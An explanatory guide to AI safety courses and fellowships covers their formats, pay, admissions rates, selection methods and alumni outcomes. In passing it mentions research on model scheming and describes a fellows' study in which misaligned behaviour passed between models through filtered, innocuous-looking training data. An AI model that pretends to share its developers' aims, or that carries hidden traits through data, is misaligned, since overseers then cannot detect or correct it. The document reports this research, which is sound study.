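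The 2026 programme covered how well each of the classic arguments for AI risk had held up against ten years of evidence. It also covered whether capable AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways, even when developers train them differently. If they do, a tool that finds deception inside one model might also work on the next. Four days can give a doctoral student an idea for a thesis, but not the practice to carry it out. People who only want the lectures can start with the organisers' archive of recordings from earlier years.

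The Cooperative AI Summer School combines talks with group projects. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. Two AI agents that each follow their owner's wishes could still start a price war that neither owner wanted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Events* lists the latest school as running from 3 to 7 August 2026 in Canada, with more emphasis on practical projects than in earlier editions. Participants could also present their own work and talk to researchers during office hours.

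This school is for people who already study or work on the subject. Beginners can take the foundation's online introduction instead. Applicants first had to send a paper, blog post or other piece of their own writing from the last two years, and the foundation invited some of them to make a full application. Students and independent researchers paid £275 and other professionals £550, which covered a hotel room, breakfasts and lunches. Those without an employer or university to pay could ask for a waiver. Participants get a digital certificate but no academic credit, though the foundation notes that their own university may accept it for credit.

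Two American universities offer students longer summer programmes in existential-risk research. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) runs a ten-week research fellowship on campus. According to *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, the latest edition was for students and early-career researchers working on AI safety, nuclear security or both. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* gives 15 March as the deadline.

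The fellowship had a wider scope the year before, when the University of Chicago also listed natural and engineered pathogens and risks that make others worse, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Fellows in 2025 could choose between $7,500 with free housing and meals, and $9,500 if they lived off campus. The difference is $200 a week, so most people without a home in Chicago would have been better off living on campus.

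Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative funded ten-week projects for Stanford students in summer 2026, with a mentor for each student, speakers and discussion groups. Applications closed on 21 March. The programme is closer to a fellowship than to a summer school, because research takes up most of the time.

### Why fellowships compete with degrees

Research fellowships don't award academic credentials, but people deciding whether to apply for a master's or a PhD could often apply for a fellowship too. The largest one described here is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security). MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that the programme has no formal link with UC Berkeley, although much of it takes place in the city of Berkeley, and that fellows get no student card. It also compares choosing mentors to applying to PhD supervisors.

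MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, or 12 hours over 12 weeks. Students on Cambridge's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience get ten hours of one-to-one supervision over nine months. MATS fellows receive $19,200, while Cambridge students pay a fee unless they have a scholarship.

The fellowship is a worse choice for someone who needs a degree, for instance to qualify for a doctorate or a job that requires a master's. It also leaves much less time for reading outside the fellow's project. According to a summary attached to MATS's guide for applicants, the programme is a poor fit for people who want structured coursework or credentials.

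In August 2026 MATS began to compete with universities for more experienced researchers too. Its new Residency lasts 6 to 24 months, will take up to 30 people a year and has three tracks. Anchor offers a two-year job as a staff researcher to people who might otherwise do a PhD or postdoc. Bridge is for experienced people who want to move into AI safety from another field, and Incubation is for those who want to found an organisation or start a new research agenda. Applications for the first intake close on 31 October 2026, and the next window opens in March 2027.

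### How MATS matches fellows with mentors

MATS divides its main programme into seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. It opened the last two in autumn 2026. The founding track is for people who want to start new AI safety projects or organisations. In the biosecurity track, one group of mentors wanted help with questions about physical defences against engineered pathogens, such as how much protective equipment to stockpile.

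Each track contains several streams. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and applicants can apply to as many as they like within the tracks that accept them for the second stage. For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS describes three stages:

1. By 6 September 2026, applicants sent in their background, two answers of 200 to 600 words and the names of two referees. They also took a 20-minute reasoning test and answered extra questions for some tracks.
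2. In September, empirical applicants take one or two tests of research judgement and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who pass choose streams and answer the mentors' questions. Applicants to the other tracks go straight to choosing streams.
3. In October and early November, mentors review the applications, often with interviews and further tests, and rank the people they would like to work with.

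MATS then combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings and sends each successful applicant one offer. In the second stage, it contacts referees only for selected candidates and sends the referees a form instead of asking for a letter. Applicants may not use language models for any part of the application unless a test or form allows it.

MATS doesn't explain exactly how it combines the rankings. One way to combine them is a standard procedure that American hospitals use, in a modified form, to hire junior doctors. Suppose two mentors, Patel and Quinn, have one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer Patel, and Chloe prefers Quinn. Patel ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Chloe. Quinn ranks Ana first, then Chloe, then Ben.

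Each applicant first applies to their favourite mentor. Patel provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana, while Quinn provisionally keeps Chloe. Ana then applies to Quinn, who prefers her and drops Chloe. Chloe applies to Patel, who prefers Ben, so she gets no offer. Ben ends up with Patel and Ana with Quinn, and no mentor and applicant would both rather have each other than the result they got. Under this procedure, Ana lost nothing by ranking Patel first, even though Patel was likely to reject her. If MATS uses something similar, applicants can rank streams honestly, without guessing which mentors will want them.

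Some mentors prefer a longer trial. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS (2025) announced that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, would take about 32 people into his stream for five weeks of online exploration. About eight of them would continue to the 12-week in-person programme. A mentor should learn far more from five weeks of work than from an interview, but an applicant with a job has to free up those weeks without knowing whether they will get a place in the main programme.

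### Twelve weeks of research, and then an extension

Fellows begin the programme by settling on a project, and the process varies by mentor. In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch their ideas at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In a stream on scheming (when a model pretends to share its developers' aims), the mentors set the overall direction. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide freedom to choose their question but won't debug their code.

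The amount of contact with mentors also varies. At the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that does mathematical research on neural networks, fellows often get two or three hours a week with a mentor. Elsewhere an hour or less is common, with questions by text message in between. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week and help when a project gets stuck. For an applicant who has never done research, a stream's meeting schedule therefore matters as well as its topic.

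Fellows usually hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. MATS expects 40 hours of work a week, but sometimes accepts 20 from exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments. It arranges J-1 visas for foreign fellows in Berkeley, but can't help with visas for London.

The length and the money have changed several times within a year, partly because MATS now runs three programmes a year.

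- Summer 2026 lasted 12 weeks and paid $15,000, with $12,000 for compute, according to MATS. Compute here means the cost of running experiments on AI models.
- Autumn 2026 was shorter, at ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December. MATS offered $5,000 a month and a further $8,000 a month for compute.
- Winter 2027 runs for 12 weeks from 19 January to 10 April and pays $1,600 a week, 28% more than in the summer.

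The website lists a compute budget of $24,000 for the winter programme, but MATS's announcement allows up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks ($24,000 over three months) and up to $16,000 a month on technical ones. MATS also provides housing, travel, and weekday lunches and dinners in addition to the stipend, which may be taxable depending on where fellows live.

Twelve weeks is short for original research, so much of the work happens afterwards. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month in the latest edition. They need an endorsement from their mentor, and reviewers assess the plan and the final presentation without knowing whose work it is. MATS estimated in January 2026 that about three quarters of fellows continue, and that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time with the organisation. People who are free for only the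 12 weeks can still take part, but will have to finish any paper in their spare time.

### ERA, Pivotal and the Iliad Fellowship

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) runs a fully funded fellowship in Cambridge. The 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September, with tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance, and technical AI safety. ERA planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity for the same weeks.

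The fellows' projects best illustrate the difference between the two governance tracks. On the governance track, a fellow who had spent ten years at Google designed a system for reporting AI incidents in British public services. A lawyer on the same track studied when companies that develop dangerous AI could be guilty of a crime. On the technical governance track, a student at Warwick asked whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to train a model across many separate sites. The answer would matter to regulators because a training run is harder to find when it doesn't need one enormous data centre.

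ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, from undergraduates to a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office. At least seven had already done another course or fellowship in AI safety or governance. One had a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and had also done MATS and another technical fellowship. Some people therefore combine degrees with several fellowships.

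Pivotal's fellowship is slightly shorter. Its summer 2026 edition ran for nine weeks at LISA in London, from 29 June to 28 August, with about 25 fellows. Each fellow had a weekly meeting with an outside mentor and another with a research manager. Pivotal expects most fellows to produce a paper or policy brief, and offers strong projects up to six more months of funding, mentorship and office space. The main application form takes less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants then have a short video interview, a task from the mentor and a personal interview. Pivotal says a good match with one mentor can matter more than an applicant's general background.

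People who liked the mathematics of the Iliad Intensive can apply for the Iliad Fellowship, three months of mentored research in the same building. The autumn 2026 edition runs from 7 September to 4 December, and Iliad gives fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Fellows can also attend the Intensive's lectures.

### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pays much more than the independent fellowships. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the weekly stipend as $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada. The American rate comes to about $65,000 over the programme and is 2.4 times the weekly rate at MATS, although MATS also provides housing. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute and can use an office in Berkeley or London.

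Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, but they must be able to program well in Python. They must also arrange their own permission to work full time in Britain, the United States or Canada. Constellation, which runs the shared office in Berkeley, handles applications and interviews. Anthropic does not guarantee anyone a job afterwards. The deadline for the cohort that starts in January 2027 is 18 October 2026.

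USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists several tracks for that cohort, including AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance". The last two could suit someone who wants to make models more capable as easily as someone who wants to make them safer, so applicants who care about the difference may want to read a track's description before choosing it.

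Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one to develop with them. Anthropic reports that more than 65% of its fellows have published work from the programme. One group studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model that showed a preference for owls generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and the second model showed the preference too. Misaligned behaviour also passed between models, even after strict filtering of the data, but only when both had started from the same base model. The result matters to any company that trains new models on text generated by old ones, because someone checking the text would see nothing wrong with it.

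In April, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot programme running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, compute and a mentor, and can work at Constellation or from home. By the end they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI asked applicants for referees' contact details, and applications closed on 3 May.

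OpenAI gives fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mostly with open models and services that anyone can buy. Fellows at both companies can therefore publish work that outsiders can repeat, but they may not learn much about how the companies train and test unreleased models. Anthropic's fellows work on the company's research priorities, so someone whose main idea is that those priorities are wrong would have more freedom at a university or an independent fellowship.

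### What participants have at the end

The last column of the table is a judgement based on each programme's format. A mentor who has met someone every week can write a detailed reference, though it may not be favourable.

| Programme and edition | Length | Pay | Output | What the participant leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | 4–5 weeks | No stipend; travel, housing and meals free | Exercises and a one-week project | Engineering skills and some code to show |
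| ML4Good, autumn 2026 | 8 days | No stipend; housing and meals free | No research paper | Basic skills and contacts |
| Iliad Intensive, November 2026 | 4 weeks | $5,000 for travel and housing | Mathematical and coding exercises | Mathematical skills |
| Human-Aligned AI Summer School, 2026 | 4 days | No stipend | None | An overview and contacts |
| Cooperative AI Summer School, 2026 | 5 days | Participants pay up to £550 | Group project | Feedback, contacts and a certificate |
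| XLab fellowship, 2025 | 10 weeks | $7,500 with housing and meals, or $9,500 | Research project | Research experience, perhaps a reference |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then up to 12 months | $19,200 with housing | Research plan and presentation | A reference, and often a paper after the extension |
| ERA, summer 2026 | 10 weeks | Full funding | Research project | Research experience and a reference |
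| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months | Funding for extensions | Paper or policy brief | A paper or brief, and a reference |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | Public output, usually a paper | A paper and a reference from inside the company |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Paper, benchmark or dataset | A published result and a reference |

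A bootcamp is the better first application for someone who can't yet program a neural network. They would probably fail the coding test for an empirical fellowship, and if admitted, they would waste much of the fellowship learning this skill. A physicist who has already published research may need only a few weeks with ARENA's public exercises before applying for a fellowship.

Applicants have to apply early. Pivotal's summer fellowship began eight weeks after its deadline, but the winter MATS programme and the OpenAI fellowship start more than four months after theirs. People who missed the September deadline for MATS can apply for a later programme, and MATS doesn't count earlier rejections against applicants.

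## Admissions figures: who gets in

Introductory courses accept most applicants, while research fellowships reject nearly all of theirs. In 2022 BlueDot received 450 applications for its alignment course and made 342 offers (76%). Pivotal puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and that of similar programmes at 1% to 5%. It takes about 25 fellows at a time, so a 3% rate implies roughly 800 applications per round.

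Many programmes publish no acceptance rate. ARENA announces how many places it has but not how many people apply. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, and none seems to be public for Cambridge's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. For some other programmes, the only figures are hearsay. The blogger yeedrag, who kept a log of applications to seven programmes, believed that ERA made offers to about 1% of its applicants. The same log lists a rate of around 18% in autumn 2025 for SPAR, a part-time online programme of mentored research.

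The fullest figures are for MATS, which accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. An unsigned analysis from May 2026, based on MATS's own records but hosted on a separate website, counts the summer 2026 applicants at each stage. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed a first screen. Of these, 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

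MATS probably became harder to get into between 2025 and 2026, although the two rates appear to show the opposite. They have different denominators, and the 4.3% for 2025 counts everyone who started the first stage, including people who gave up. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, so 6.7% of people who completed their applications got in. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a higher number of places, about 120, but completed applications had risen by half.

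| Programme and round | Rate | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Online alignment course, summer 2021 | 67% | About 250 applicants |
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 76% | 450 applicants |
| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | 24% | 274 people who filled in an interest form |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | About 18% | Applicants (hearsay) |
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% | Applicants |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% | Everyone who started the first stage |
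| MATS, summer 2025 | About 7% | Those who completed every stage |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 2,203 applicants |
| Pivotal, 2026 | About 3% | Applicants in a typical round |
| ERA, recent round | About 1% | Applicants (hearsay) |

### Why low rates mislead

According to Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish one this year. The acceptance rates come from her own study, which she described in the spring as coming soon but which doesn't seem to have appeared by early October. If every fellowship accepted 3% of applications, filling that many places would take 67,000 to 83,000 applications. The real total must be lower, because programmes like SPAR accept far more than 3%, but applications probably still far outnumber applicants.

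Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship can truthfully report a 3% acceptance rate, but together they have 150 places, enough for 15% of the applicants.

An applicant with a 3% chance at each of five programmes would have a 14% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97^5) if the results were independent. They aren't, because all five programmes see much the same CV and may hear from the same referees. Some also share test results. According to yeedrag, applicants to Astra, a fellowship at Constellation, can reuse the coding score and references from their MATS application, so a poor coding score can count against them twice.

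Suppose instead that one applicant in ten is strong and has a 20% chance at each programme, while everyone else has a 1.1% chance. These numbers are invented, but they also give an average rate of 3%. After five applications, a strong applicant has a 67% chance of at least one offer, and anyone else has about a 5% chance. The average is about 12%, a little below 14%, because strong applicants often get several offers.

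The log fits this pattern. The applicant who kept it got offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, but not from MATS. If the hearsay acceptance rates are right, someone with average and independent chances at each programme would get into both SPAR and ERA about once in 550 tries.

About 26% of MATS's applicants for summer 2026 had applied to the programme before. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, at least one stream ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Knowing the form may help, and people who have gained no experience since their rejection may be less likely to reapply.

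### What admission tells an employer

An employer wants to know how likely it is that someone who got into a programme is strong. Bayes' rule gives the answer from three numbers: the share of applicants who are strong, the programme's acceptance rate for strong applicants, and its rate for the rest. With the invented figures above, the answer is about two-thirds:

P(strong | admitted) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.011 × 0.90) = 0.67.

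The programme admits 20 of its 100 strong applicants and about 10 of the other 900. The table compares it with three other invented programmes that have the same applicants.

| Invented programme | Strong applicants accepted | Others accepted | Overall rate | Share of the class who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship with good selectors | 20% | 1.1% | 3% | 67% |
| Fellowship with poor selectors | 6% | 2.7% | 3% | 20% |
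| Fellowship that draws lots | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Open introductory course | 95% | 74% | 76% | 12.5% |

A place on the open course tells an employer little about whether a candidate is strong, since about one in eight of the class is strong, compared with one in ten of the applicants. A 3% acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that a programme's fellows are strong either. The fellowship that selects by lottery is as hard to get into as the first fellowship, but its fellows are no stronger on average than its applicants.

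An employer learns even less from a rejection. The fellowship with good selectors rejects 80 of the 100 strong applicants, so about 8% of the people it rejects are strong, only slightly fewer than before. With 30 places, even perfect selectors would have to reject 70 of the strong applicants.

One reader commenting on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) argued that fellowships do some of the filtering for organisations with few recruiters. The value of this filtering depends on which row of the table real fellowships resemble.

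### How well programmes choose

In summer 2026 MATS largely used a language model to make its biggest cut to the applicant pool. The model graded applications against a rubric, and the roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants on the empirical track went on to the mentors. According to MATS, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience counted in full if it was directly relevant to the applicant's chosen streams, but at only 60% if it was distant from them. If an alignment researcher and a physicist with distant experience both earned 4 points for research skills before this adjustment, the physicist's total would be 0.8 points lower, and she would need more than two extra points for technical skills to catch up.

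The unnamed analyst found this score useful for ruling people out, since mentors rarely ranked anyone from near the bottom. Ranking good candidates is harder. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the applications of three earlier groups of fellows with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The analyst concluded that fine ranking among the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

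These percentages are rough because each comes from fewer than 70 people. They also cover only fellows, and any test looks weaker in a group that selectors have already narrowed. The selectors may therefore be better at telling strong applicants from weak ones than at predicting which fellow will do best.

The coding test was a worse predictor of performance. Successful applicants tended to have higher scores than unsuccessful ones, but among fellows the score had almost no relation to mentors' ratings (MATS, 2026). MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* describes the test as picking out something that doesn't carry over into research during the fellowship. One applicant, yeedrag, got full marks but no offer, and knew people who had got in with 480 or 500 out of 600. The analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still has a coding test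 for winter 2027, but it takes three to five hours instead of about two, so it may measure something different.

Certificates don't seem to help much with getting into MATS. The 2026 form asked applicants to list the AI safety courses and programmes they had done, and MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines whether such answers predict who gets ranked. The analyst concludes that the list probably added little and that questions about the depth of applicants' involvement might work better. The most informative references came from people at AI safety organisations. A course can still lead to such a reference if the participant does a good project and an expert sees it.

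MATS also scored how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. The analyst called this an easy and effective way to screen applicants, but it could penalise someone with good reasons to disagree with the reference ranking.

The difficulty extends beyond MATS. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Thomas-Walters considers the cutoff for admission relatively arbitrary, and these ratings suggest she is right about people close to it.

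Someone who works with ML4Good said it admits only applicants who meet its standard, so if only 15 do, it runs a bootcamp for 15 even if it could take 25. But the person agreed that the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates probably differ very little. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said its mentors decide who gets in. They are volunteers, he said, and won't work with people they haven't chosen.

Żurek argues that fellowships lose good people when they review applications hurriedly. Some fellowships get thousands of applications, and even the best assessment methods predict candidates' performance only moderately well. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of MATS's 2,203 applications, the first reading would take 367 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. This workload explains the appeal of using a language model, but Żurek reports that people who run fellowships are usually sceptical of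 using one for more than rejecting obvious mismatches.

She also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. She thinks too few applicants may be good enough, and reviewers may also be missing some who are. Her evidence for the unfilled places is in the unpublished study, and she had been around the field for only four months when she wrote.

Critics also argue that MATS's prestige, and the well-paid industry jobs that can follow, attract people who are good at machine learning but have little interest in existential risk. On this view, the acceptance rate could fall while the class gets weaker. MATS's side replies that fellows' technical ability has risen, and that more and more mentors mainly want people who can carry out research. According to MATS, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The flat ratings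 weaken any claim of steady improvement, but they don't settle the argument, because the critics dispute the priorities of the mentors who give them.

### What applying costs

yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer. The general form took four hours, the questions for individual streams 13, the coding test two, and a mentor's work test three. MATS had told applicants for summer 2026 to allow one to two hours for the general form, which is only the first step. ERA's whole process took the same applicant three and a half hours and led to an offer. All seven applications took about 61 hours.

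The time an applicant spends applying for each offer depends on her chances. If an application takes three hours, someone with a 20% chance each time will spend an average of 15 hours per offer, while someone with a 1.1% chance will spend about 270. An applicant can't be sure of her chances beforehand, but reaching the interviews a few times is an encouraging sign, even without an offer.

*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* argues that the application process favours people with plenty of free time over the best candidates. It was written by a MATS fellow who applied to seven programmes from South Africa and got several rejections before being accepted by MATS. Programmes often set their deadlines for the same weekend, and some don't announce later rounds in advance. Spending 20 minutes reading about each of ten mentors takes more than three hours, before the applicant has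 answered any questions. The fellow suggests allowing two weekends for each round so that people with full-time jobs can keep up.

The fellow also wants programmes to write letters of recommendation for promising people they reject, giving specific strengths, weaknesses and the reason for the rejection. Żurek suggests letting applicants who nearly got into one fellowship go straight to the second round of another. With either change, the next programme could skip a first reading and the applicant could skip another form. But a detailed letter takes much longer to write than a standard rejection, and the next programme has to trust the first one's judgement. The fellow suspects that only the largest programmes could start the practice.

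## Where former participants end up

Research fellowships that track their alumni tend to report that about four in five now work in AI safety. BlueDot's figures for its much shorter courses range from a quarter to just over a third. No programme has published the same figure for applicants it rejected, so it is unclear how many participants would have ended up working in AI safety anyway.

### BlueDot's class of 2022

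The fullest study of an introductory course is BlueDot's follow-up of the 342 people on its 2022 alignment course. Staff read the CVs and career plans in the original applications and estimated that 18 people (5%) already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 they sent a survey, and they also searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They counted 123 people (36%, though BlueDot reports 37%) who now did such work more or less full time.

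BlueDot divides the increase of 105 people into two groups, based on their course applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had a rough plan for getting in. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find useful jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot compared those plans with what they did next and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

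The course cost BlueDot £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. The cost of each additional worker depends on who counts.

| Workers credited to the course | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | About £1,400 |
| All of those with no earlier interest in such a career | 20 | About £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | About £13,700 |

The first row assumes that none of the 85 would have managed without the course, which is hard to believe of people who already had a plan. The second assumes that all of them would have, which is probably too harsh. The third reflects BlueDot's main discussion, which credits the course with only "most" of the 20, although its conclusion credits the course with all of them.

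BlueDot also had little idea who came to the sessions in 2022. The 342 people counted are those it offered places to, so someone who dropped out after a week and found a job in AI safety a year later would count as a success. Because the field was growing, some of these people would have joined it anyway.

A comparison group would help with that last problem, and BlueDot has one. It turned down 108 of its 450 applicants that year and could look them up in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of them had since entered the field. The share was about 32% among the 324 participants who started outside it, so the course could account for the difference of 12 percentage points. That is about 40 people, at a cost of a little under £4,000 each. Even with a real figure, the comparison would probably overstate the course's effect, since BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker applicants.

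BlueDot Impact currently says on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. This is hard to assess because it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates behind the percentage. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people in total are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot has trained a very large part of the field, or the claim covers a narrower group of graduates or a wider range of jobs than a reader would assume.

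### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 78% of the 72 who answered were doing alignment work. The response rate was 46%, so the share among all alumni could be from about 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

Both extremes are unlikely. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, which suggests a figure somewhat below 78%. But in its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. The cutoff gave everyone at least nine months to find work. In another call a few months later, MATS gave "about 80%" for alumni in general. MATS did not explain in either call how it traced people.

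MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. The unnamed analyst who studied MATS's records advises treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect, because alumni who are doing well are more likely to reply.

MATS also published a smaller, less favourable follow-up of the 36 fellows who continued their research in an extension from April to July 2024. They had been selected from 50 applicants. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 responded. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three were unemployed. Because half the group did not respond, the full-time share of all 36 could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%.

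Most of the 36 had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do this and succeeded, though one person took a technical job outside safety at one. A third of those who answered were doing independent research, which can mean anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its careers support and proposed to identify at-risk people earlier, such as those with visa problems or no backup plan.

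The gap between 61% and 80% may partly reflect timing. Someone who needs a year to find a job will still be looking when surveyed after five months, but will have one by the next survey. The earlier figure is more relevant to applicants who will have to pay rent while they look.

### What other programmes count as success

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, makes the broadest comparison. Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and estimated that 80% of the alumni now worked in AI safety. Because he searched for people himself, the figure doesn't depend on who answers surveys, so the true share at MATS is unlikely to be anywhere near 36%.

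He produced the estimate quickly, though, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. One of the nine programmes trains journalists, and it's unclear whether a reporter who covers AI companies should be counted. Żurek is cautious about the 80% figure and suspects that fewer people stay in the field after short or online fellowships.

Even a clear definition can leave out something readers care about. Clay counted about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. People who think those companies are creating the danger would subtract these fellows, and some would also subtract those on the safety teams.

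The Anthropic Fellows Program uses a narrower measure, which is how many fellows Anthropic itself hires. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety. Anthropic knows whom it employs, so the figure does not depend on survey responses. But it reflects the company's recruitment as much as the fellows' progress, since Anthropic selected the fellows and watched them work for four months before deciding whom to hire. Some could have got the job by applying directly. Anthropic also says it has helped "many more" to work on safety elsewhere, but gives no number.

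ARENA judges each edition, including that of January and February 2026, by four aims: to find good participants, teach them machine-learning skills, introduce them to the AI safety community, and speed up their move into the field. Several of its reports list participants' enjoyment first among the results. ARENA reports that the 33 people on its fourth edition rated it 9.1 out of 10, the 28 on the fifth 9.3, and the 27 on the sixth 8.9. Participants rated a recent MATS programme 9.4. Ratings this similar are of little use for comparing programmes, and they don't show whether participants changed jobs after the five weeks in London.

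ARENA also considers it useful when participants discover that alignment engineering doesn't suit them. This is reasonable, since losing a month is better than losing the time a doctorate takes, but few outcomes would then count as a failure. One reader of its reports objected that five weeks with all expenses paid is not a cheap way to find out, and that there was no cost figure to judge it by.

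AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a team working on a research project, is one of the few programmes that paid outsiders to assess it. It hired Arb Research, a consultancy, when it was running out of money. In its appeal for donations, AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary result that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. In a later appeal, it counted 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations among its alumni.

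The camp's cost per researcher can't be compared with BlueDot's £1,400 because BlueDot counted anyone who worked on AI safety, including people in governance or operations, while Arb counted only researchers. Neither figure excludes people who would have entered the field without help. According to the assessment, the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it to enter the field.

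| Programme | What counts as success | Result | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Roughly full-time AI safety work two years later | 36% | Staff searched online and ran a survey |
| BlueDot, all courses | An "impactful role" within six months | 25% | Not stated |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Alignment work | 78% of those who answered | Survey with a 46% response |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security | 80% | Not stated |
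| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time AI safety work after five months | 61% of those who answered | Half the group answered |
| Anthropic Fellows | A full-time safety job at Anthropic | Over 35% | Anthropic's own count |
| ARENA, editions four to six | Four aims, one of them about careers | Enjoyment of 8.9 to 9.3 out of 10 | Participants' ratings |
| AI Safety Camp | A new AI safety researcher | One per $12,000–$30,000 | Outside assessment |
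| Nine fellowships | Work in AI safety | 80% | Clay looked up profiles |

Other claims appear only in advertising. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a London research programme, stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, a European policy programme, gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. ERA was more careful in 2023, when it wrote that its account of what former fellows were doing was not intended as proof of impact. Its *Alumni outcomes* now presents selected success stories, which do not show what outcomes are typical.

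### Would they have got there anyway?

People choose these programmes because they already care about the subject. Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that for this reason "you'll never know the counterfactual" of the steps people take after a course. A comparison group could show much of what participants would have done without the course, so "never" is too strong, but the existing figures don't show this.

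Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to do months of unpaid alignment research are the most likely to find their own way into the field. A programme that admitted only such people could report that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety even if it had taught them nothing.

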